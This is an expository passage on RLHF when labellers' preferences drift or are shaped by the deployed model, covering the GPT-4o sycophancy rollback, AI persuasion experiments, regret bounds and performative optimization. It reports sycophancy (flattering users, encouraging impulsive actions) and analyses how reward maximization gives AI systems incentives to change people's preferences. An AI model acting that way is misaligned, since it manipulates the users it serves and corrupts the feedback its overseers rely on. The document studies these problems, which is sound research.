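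In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

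Here the label source changes, and the new source has a constant bias. Changing the mixture of sources can move the target even if the preferences in each source stay fixed. For example, suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.5 more reward than an agreeable one, while users' ratings give it 0.5 less. If the ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the combined gap in favour of the candid answer is 0.5 − w. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that picks each answer half the time, the optimal policy gives the candid answer 95% of the time at w = 0.2 and 27% of the time at w = 0.6.

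OpenAI did not report measuring whether using GPT-4o changed what people liked. But in its first account of the episode, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

### Judgements that change with use

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a month-long study, gives more direct evidence that ratings depend on exposure. Steering vectors are a way to adjust a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. On average, people rated models that sought a personal relationship with the user as more engaging and likeable than models that avoided one, but this appeal declined with continued use. The researchers conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training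 overestimate how much people will like this behaviour in the long run.

This is a change in preferences, but in the opposite direction from the two-response example in the previous section, where people came to like a response more as they saw it more often. Habituation corresponds to a negative κ. With κ = −0.8 and β = 0.1, retraining in that example alternates, after several rounds, between giving the first response 98% and 2% of the time, because people tire of whichever response they have just been getting. The study measured ratings of engagement and liking, so we can't use it to estimate how large κ would be for pairwise comparisons.

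Conversations with a model can also affect later choices. In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. The researchers warn that the change might not last, since people made this choice immediately after the conversation. They were also choosing between an AI and a person, while labellers choose between two responses to a prompt.

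The best causal evidence concerns political opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on UK policy, had a text conversation with an AI or human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers assigned the partners at random, and a control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. Half of the conversations with persuaders lasted 14 minutes or less.

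Across the first two experiments, the AI models raised agreement by 13.9 points relative to the control group. Elite competitive debaters raised it by 8.3 points in the first experiment. Among people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI.

Most of this effect faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 people who gave new ratings, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect may fade less among labellers in the loop, because someone who uses a model every day and labels every week has always talked to it recently.

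The experiments show that people's attitudes changed, but they did not measure whether comparison labels changed too. The models were instructed to persuade, unlike an ordinary assistant, and participants did not compare pairs of chatbot responses before and after the persuasion attempt. People who have come to support a policy seem likely to prefer answers that favour it, but this remains untested.

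Hackenburg and colleagues also found signs of a constant bias. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Labellers may be similarly poor at noticing false claims.

Participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* changed their numerical opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions. Without a control group, this figure doesn't measure the model's influence, because some people would probably have given a different number the second time even without a discussion.

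### The missing measurement

The theorems assume that the deployed policy has no effect on how labellers compare fixed pairs of responses. A search found no direct measurement of this effect between retraining rounds, though developers may have measured it without publishing the results.

Asking people to judge old pairs again can reveal a change but not its cause. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) fitted models to people's answers from one session and tested them on later answers. A model's error rate should stay about the same over time if people's answers are merely noisy, but rise if their preferences change. For one group of participants, the error rate rose in three of four settings. The study examined changes over time, not the influence of a deployed model.

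A randomized experiment would separate them:

1. Choose two versions of the model, such as those before and after one retraining round.
2. Before anyone uses them, assemble a fixed set of response pairs. Some pairs should contrast the kinds of response on which the versions differ most.
3. Assign labellers at random to use one version for several weeks.
4. Ask all of them to compare the same pairs, with the same question and interface, without revealing which model wrote what.
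5. Compare the two groups' win rates on each pair.

If the label law is fixed, the groups' win rates differ only by chance. General drift affects both groups alike, and random assignment prevents the versions from attracting different kinds of labeller. Because the pairs are fixed, a difference can't come from the responses people saw during labelling.

In the two-response example, this experiment would estimate κ. If one version gives the first response 70% of the time and the other gives it 30% of the time, the reward gap differs between the groups by 0.4κ. At β = 0.1, retraining can lock in one of the responses once κ exceeds 0.4. At κ = 0.4, the first response wins 52% of comparisons in one group and 48% in the other.

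If all labels were independent, a standard test would need about 2,450 labels per group to detect this difference 80% of the time. If each person instead judges 50 pairs of this type, and any two labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the test needs about 8,500 labels per group, from 170 people. The total for both groups, 17,000 labels, is slightly more than 1% of the 1.4 million comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2.

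The several weeks of use may be harder to arrange than the labels, but a study of similar length has been done. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* reports an experiment, run with OpenAI, in which people used an AI every day for a month and were randomly assigned to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The proposed experiment would vary the version of the model instead of the topic.

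It would also help to repeat the comparisons some weeks after people stop using the assigned version, since Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that an effect could fade. The researchers should also follow up people who stop early. Otherwise, if people who dislike a version quit, their absence from the results would make it look as if the version had changed their minds.

Finding no difference would support pooling labels from those two versions, at least for similar pairs and similar periods of use. Comparisons don't measure reward levels, so the researchers could add Chatbot Arena's "both are bad" option to check whether satisfaction differs. However, people who have used a better model may simply apply a higher standard.

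## Guarantees for preferences that drift or respond

If that experiment found a difference, a developer could no longer pool labels from different rounds, and the earlier sample bounds would not apply. Some theorems allow the label distribution to change, but assume limits on how fast preferences change or on how people respond to the policies they use. These theorems also use different benchmarks, so two similar rates can guarantee very different things.

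### Drift that ignores the learner

When preferences change for outside reasons, such as news or fashion, old labels reduce random error but describe tastes that people no longer have. A sliding window handles this by using only the labels from the last W rounds. For example, if two responses are about equally good, their reward gap drifts by 0.001 per round, and people compare them 100 times per round, the window holds 100W comparisons, but the oldest may reflect a gap that has since changed by as much as 0.001W.

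| Rounds of labels kept | Typical random error in the gap | Error from outdated labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.005 |
| 34 | 0.034 | 0.017 |
| 200 | 0.014 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.500 |

The sum of the two errors is smallest at about 34 rounds. Discounting has a similar effect without a sharp cutoff. It multiplies the weight of a label from k rounds ago by γ^k, where γ is slightly below 1. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.97 works roughly like a window of 33 rounds. (This γ has nothing to do with the curvature constant in the basic bound.)

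To prove a rate, theorists need to limit the total drift. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, do this for K responses and no prompts. If P_t(a,b) is the probability that a beats b in round t, the variation budget is

V_T = Σ_t max over a, b of |P_t(a,b) − P_{t−1}(a,b)|.

They measure dynamic regret, in which the benchmark response can change every round. The regret in a round is the benchmark's average probability of beating the learner's two responses, minus ½. A learner has zero regret if, in every round, both of its responses are the current best response.

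The algorithm runs two copies of a standard bandit method. One copy picks the first response, the other picks the second, and each treats a win as a reward of 1. After every round, the algorithm gives each response a small share of the total weight. A response that lost many comparisons long ago can therefore regain weight quickly once people begin to prefer it.

Up to logarithms, the dynamic regret is of order (K·V_T)^(1/3) · T^(2/3). If preferences change only through S abrupt switches, it is of order √(SKT). Saha and Gupta prove matching lower bounds. The algorithm needs to know V_T or S in advance to reach these rates.

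With K = 10, V_T = 10 and a million rounds, the first formula gives a regret of 0.046 per round, compared with 0.003 for fixed preferences. If the drift continues at the same pace, V_T grows in proportion to T, so the average regret stays at 0.046 however many rounds are added. Steady drift may therefore make high accuracy impossible, regardless of the number of comparisons.

The choice of benchmark also affects the rate. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (2024) ranks responses by their average win rate against a range of opponents. Its lower bound on regret includes a term of order V^(1/4) · T^(3/4) · K^(1/2), where V is the total variation. With the same numbers, that term is 0.18 per round. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) proves a dynamic regret bound for numerical rewards instead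 of comparisons. One part of the bound grows with H, the number of rounds of data used, and the other shrinks as 1/√H, which is the same trade-off as in the table.

### Discounting old labels in DPO

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply discounting to language models. Their reward function r(x,a,t) depends on time, and they multiply each comparison's term in the DPO loss by a power of γ that gets smaller as the comparison gets older.

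Their theorem covers a fixed dataset of n comparisons and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d features, up to normalization. It assumes that the reference policy covers all the features, that every time step has a similar number of comparisons, and that the developer knows a limit B_T on how far the optimal policy's parameters move in total. The benchmark is the best KL-regularized policy for the preferences at the end. The learned policy's reward falls short of that policy's by an amount of order

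d · B_T^(1/2) · n^(−1/4).

Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons, rather than the four times needed at a √(1/n) rate. The number of time steps grows with n, so under steady drift the total drift B_T grows in proportion to n and the bound gets worse as data accumulate. The bound shrinks only if B_T grows more slowly than √n.

The theorem sets γ = 1 − √(B_T/(dT)). In the paper's simulation, with d = 8 parameters and T = 100 time steps, the parameters move a total distance B_T of about 3.1, so the formula gives γ ≈ 0.94. The final accuracy was about the same for all values of γ from 0.5 to 0.9, which is reassuring because a developer would rarely know B_T.

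They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on simulated drift. In one test, the source of the labels switched from one reward model to another at a certain time step. When the switch came late and changed most of the labels, ordinary DPO's accuracy on the new preferences was up to 20% lower than the discounted version's. In another test, opinions moved gradually from those of the United States towards those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The discounted version predicted more than 60% of preferences correctly and ordinary DPO about 55%. Adding the time step to the prompt made little difference, so including the labeller's state in the prompt may not be enough in practice, even when the developer knows it.

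The experimenters set the drift in advance, so the trained policy could not affect it. Son and colleagues expect the method to adapt easily to online learning, but their theorem doesn't cover new comparisons that the learner requests.

### When the learner causes the drift

A variation budget limits how much preferences change, whatever the cause, so it can also count changes due to the deployed policy. Suppose, as in the earlier convergence condition, that a change of policy shifts rewards by at most s times the total change in probability, ignoring shifts common to all responses. The gap between two rewards then changes by at most 2s times that total. Since the slope of the logistic function is at most ¼, each win probability changes by at most s/2 times the total. Over the whole run,

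V_T ≤ (s/2) · Σ_t ‖π_{t+1} − π_t‖₁.

The budget stays small if the policy moves slowly and then settles. In the two-response example with κ = 0.8 and β = 0.1, suppose the developer starts at p = 0.55 and moves the policy only 1% of the way towards that round's optimum in each round. The first response's win rate rises from 51% to 59.5% and stays there, so the budget is about 0.085 however long the run lasts. If the developer knows the reward gap exactly in each round, the total regret in KL-regularized value against the best policy for the current reward is about 1.7, or less than 0.0002 per round over 10,000 rounds.

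The learner tracks people's preferences almost perfectly, yet ends near p = 0.98. If the first response's reward is the one that stays at 0, this policy earns 0.40 less per round than the performative optimum. This gap can arise in other settings too, because if a learner's policy settles at π and its regret against the best policy for the current reward vanishes, then π is the best policy for the reward that π induces. That makes π performatively stable, but not necessarily optimal.

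Slow updates can still prevent overshooting. When people tire of whatever they see most (κ = −0.8), full retraining makes the policy alternate between giving the first response 98% and 2% of the time. If the developer moves the policy only halfway toward the retrained one in each round, p goes from 0.55 to 0.48, then to 0.51, and converges to ½.

### People who remember earlier policies

Dynamic regret accepts the current preferences, even if the learner's earlier choices caused them. Policy regret, which Arora, Dekel and Tewari introduced in 2012, compares the learner with someone who used a single policy from the start. Let R_t(π_1, …, π_t) be the reward in round t after that sequence of policies. Then

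policy regret = max over π of Σ_t R_t(π, …, π) − Σ_t R_t(π_1, …, π_t).

In the first sum, people's preferences respond to π throughout. If the reward depends only on the current policy, each term is the performative value of π, and the benchmark is the performative optimum.

No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret if people's memory is unlimited. Suppose labellers permanently adopt the tastes that their first model gives them, so later exploration can't undo the first choice. In one world, starting with policy A leads to a reward of 1 in every later round, while starting with B leads to 0. In another, the rewards are swapped. The learner has to choose before it has any data, so in at least one of these worlds it chooses wrongly with probability at least ½, and its expected loss over T rounds is about T/2.

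A bound is possible if the reward depends only on the current policy and the policies from the previous m rounds. The learner divides the run into blocks of τ rounds and uses one policy throughout each block.

1. After a switch, the old policy still affects the reward for up to m rounds. With T/τ blocks, this costs at most about mT/τ.
2. The learner treats each block as one step of an ordinary bandit algorithm. For a short list of candidate policies, that algorithm's regret grows like the square root of the number of steps, so the cost in rounds is about τ · √(T/τ) = √(Tτ).
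3. The two costs are equal at τ = m^(2/3) · T^(1/3), which gives policy regret of order m^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

Suppose a round lasts a week and the developer plans for ten years. If people's preferences adapt within four weeks, the formula gives about 20 weeks per policy, which allows 26 deployments. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the persuasion effect they measured had faded after five to ten months. If effects on labels last for 26 weeks, each policy should run for about 71 weeks, allowing only seven deployments. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound on average loss is then about 0.37 per week, which is a very weak guarantee.

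The block argument also assumes that the learner observes its reward, which comparisons don't reveal.

### Searching for the performative optimum

Performative learning usually assumes that the data depend only on the model currently in use. Even under this assumption, a developer has data only for models already deployed and has to extrapolate to others, as *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) points out. In RLHF, old conversations may contain responses like those of a new policy, but they don't show what people would prefer after using that policy. To find out, the developer has to deploy it, wait for preferences to adjust and then ask people what they prefer.

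Treating every policy as a separate bandit arm would require far too many deployments. In their 2022 work on performative bandits, Jagadeesan et al. use each deployment to learn about other policies too. Data collected under π reveal the reward r_π, so the learner can calculate how any other policy π′ would perform under that reward. If the learner also knows how strongly rewards respond to the policy, it can bound the performative value of π′ without deploying it.

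In the two-response example, suppose κ = 0.8, β = 0.1, and the second response's reward is fixed at 0. Suppose also that the learner can observe rewards and knows that the first response's reward changes by at most 0.8 times the change in p.

1. Deploy p = ½, where both rewards are 0. Any other policy p′ has a performative value of at most 0.8 · |p′ − ½| minus its KL penalty.
2. Deploy p = 0.98, where the value is 0.32. For every policy between 0.04 and 0.96, the limit from step 1 is below 0.32, so the learner can rule them all out.
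3. Deploy p = 0.02, where the value is −0.07. Policies below 0.04 can't do much better, so the optimum lies above 0.96.

Three deployments are enough here because the policy is a single number. The number of regions to check can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. Step 2 fails with comparisons alone, because the labels determine a reward gap of 0.38 but not a value of 0.32.

*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) uses gradients instead and proves that its algorithm converges to the performative optimum. A small change in the policy affects performative value both by changing the responses evaluated under the current reward and by shifting the reward itself. The algorithm includes an estimate of this shift, which ordinary retraining ignores.

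At the end point near p = 0.98, the part of the gradient due to different responses is zero. If the second response's reward stays at 0, the shift adds 0.78 per unit of p and pushes p higher. If the first response's reward stays at 0, the shift contributes only −0.02, and small gradient steps stop at a local peak near p = 0.97, although the performative optimum is close to p = 0. Any guarantee that gradient steps reach the optimum has to rule out cases like this.

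Performative reinforcement learning also requires deploying policies, for the same reason. Each round of Mandal and colleagues' repeated retraining uses data from the currently deployed policy. Chen and Huang's method searches for the performative optimum by evaluating slightly altered policies. In RLHF, people would have to use each one long enough for their preferences to settle.

### Counting deployments

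In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020), the learner chooses after each new sample whether to deploy the updated model, which shifts the data, or first collect more data under the old one. Deploying too soon can prevent convergence, but a learner that never deploys can't reach a stable point.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, ask how many deployments stability requires. They note that a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their answer uses a mixture, which is a random choice among several models. A mixture is stable to within ε if no single model would have had an average loss more than ε lower than the mixture's on the data the mixture produced.

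A stable mixture can exist even if no single model is stable. In the earlier case, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. Suppose a forecaster chooses randomly between 50% and 49.9% with equal probability. The two outcomes are then equally likely, and the average squared error is 0.2505. The best single forecast for those outcomes is 50%, with an error of 0.25, so the mixture is stable to within 0.0005.

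For a convex loss with d parameters, Farina and Perdomo find such a mixture in about d · log(1/ε) deployments, using about d/ε² samples, up to further logarithmic factors. The data may respond to the model in any way, even discontinuously. An earlier method needed a number of deployments polynomial in 1/ε. When ε is at most 1/d, a lower bound shows that the new number of deployments is nearly optimal in the worst case.

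This theorem can apply to refitting a reward model. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the weights of a linear reward, and the data induced by a deployment can include both new response pairs and changed labels. With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the formulas give about 460 deployments and a million comparisons, ignoring constants and further logarithmic factors. Meta collected more comparisons than that for Llama 2, but 460 deployments would take almost nine years at one a week. The theorem also assumes that people respond to a given reward model in the same way every time the developer deploys it, so their responses can't depend on earlier deployments.

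The guarantee concerns prediction, not the value of the policy. In the two-response example with κ = 0.8, the policies near 0.02, at ½ and near 0.98 all come from performatively stable reward models, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing among them.

Wei and colleagues' lock-in theorems do combine performative effects with preference feedback, but they depend on an assumed rule for how tastes drift.

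| Approach | What preferences depend on | Benchmark | Rate, up to logarithms | What RLHF would also need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and Gupta | Time, within a budget V_T | Best response in each round | Regret (K·V_T)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | Prompts, shared features and a KL penalty |
| Son and colleagues | Time, within a budget B_T | Best policy for the final preferences | Error d · B_T^(1/2) · n^(−1/4) | New comparisons during training |
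| Policy regret | The current policy and those of the last m rounds | Best policy used from the start | Regret m^(1/3) · T^(2/3) for a short list of policies | Observable rewards and a larger policy class |
| Performative bandits | The current policy | Performative optimum | Can grow exponentially with the number of parameters | Observable rewards and far fewer deployments |
| Farina and Perdomo | The current model, in any way | Stable mixture | d · log(1/ε) deployments | A guarantee about policy value |

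### What a full theorem would need

A theorem that covered preferences shaped by the RLHF loop would need a model of how labellers respond. The model would have to limit how strongly and for how long a policy affects labels, since permanent effects make low policy regret impossible.

Labelling may itself change people's preferences. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research showing that after people make a choice, they often value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. The sample bounds favour comparisons between responses of similar quality, because those labels are the most informative about reward gaps. If the finding carries over to labelling, these comparisons may also change people's preferences the most.

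The theorem would also need information that puts rewards under different policies on one scale, because comparisons do not determine the performative optimum. Even numerical ratings would need a fixed reference point, such as the outside option mentioned earlier.

Finally, the theorem would have to bound the number of deployments as well as the number of comparisons. More comparisons can make the estimate for a deployed policy more precise, but they don't show how people would respond to a policy nobody has used. Exploration can also harm users, because each trial policy can change the people who use it.

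With these three elements, the block argument gives a guarantee for a short list of candidate policies. Extending the guarantee to the enormous number of policies a language model can represent would be much harder.

### The objection to maximizing influenceable reward

A full theorem of this kind would guarantee convergence to the performative optimum. Carroll and colleagues argue that when people's reward functions depend on the system, maximizing reward can favour changing those people. They say an objective gives an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes a person's reward function evolve differently than it would if the system did nothing.

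They prove that such incentives arise in a simple setting. A person has one of two reward functions, and a particular action switches them permanently to the other. The system adds up reward as the person experiences it. If the long-run average reward after the switch can exceed the best average without it, even slightly, then every optimal policy causes the switch over a sufficiently long horizon. For example, if the switch loses 20 units of reward at first and then adds 0.1 per round, the gain offsets the loss after 200 rounds. The person's initial objection counts only towards that one-time loss. The forecaster in Tsoy and colleagues' model had a similar incentive, since steering the event made it easier to predict.

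The standard loop is a contextual bandit and doesn't plan ahead. According to Carroll and colleagues, a short horizon removes some incentives to influence people but can create others. Clickbait attracts clicks now but reduces trust later, so a system with a short horizon may choose it while one with a longer horizon avoids it. Carroll and colleagues also compare standard RLHF to using a person's final preferences, because labellers judge responses after reading them. A response can therefore be rated higher for persuading the reader, even if the system never plans beyond that response. The two-response loop doesn't plan ahead either, but it still ends near 0.98 or 0.02.

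A developer could instead use people's preferences at one chosen time. Son and colleagues describe their method roughly as fitting a model to present preferences for future use. Carroll and colleagues object to this approach with the example of Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate living as one. A system that always uses his initial preferences makes him a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he becomes.

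Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems inevitably shape preferences and that some influence is legitimate, as in education or public health. Carroll and colleagues also accept that influence can be beneficial, as with a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot. Kanwal and Tran propose governing how preferences develop, using criteria such as whether people endorse the change on reflection and whether the system manipulated them. A regret bound would then need a measure of these criteria as well as reward. In the two-response example, a developer would have to ask people whether they endorse how their tastes changed, because their choice between two responses doesn't show this.
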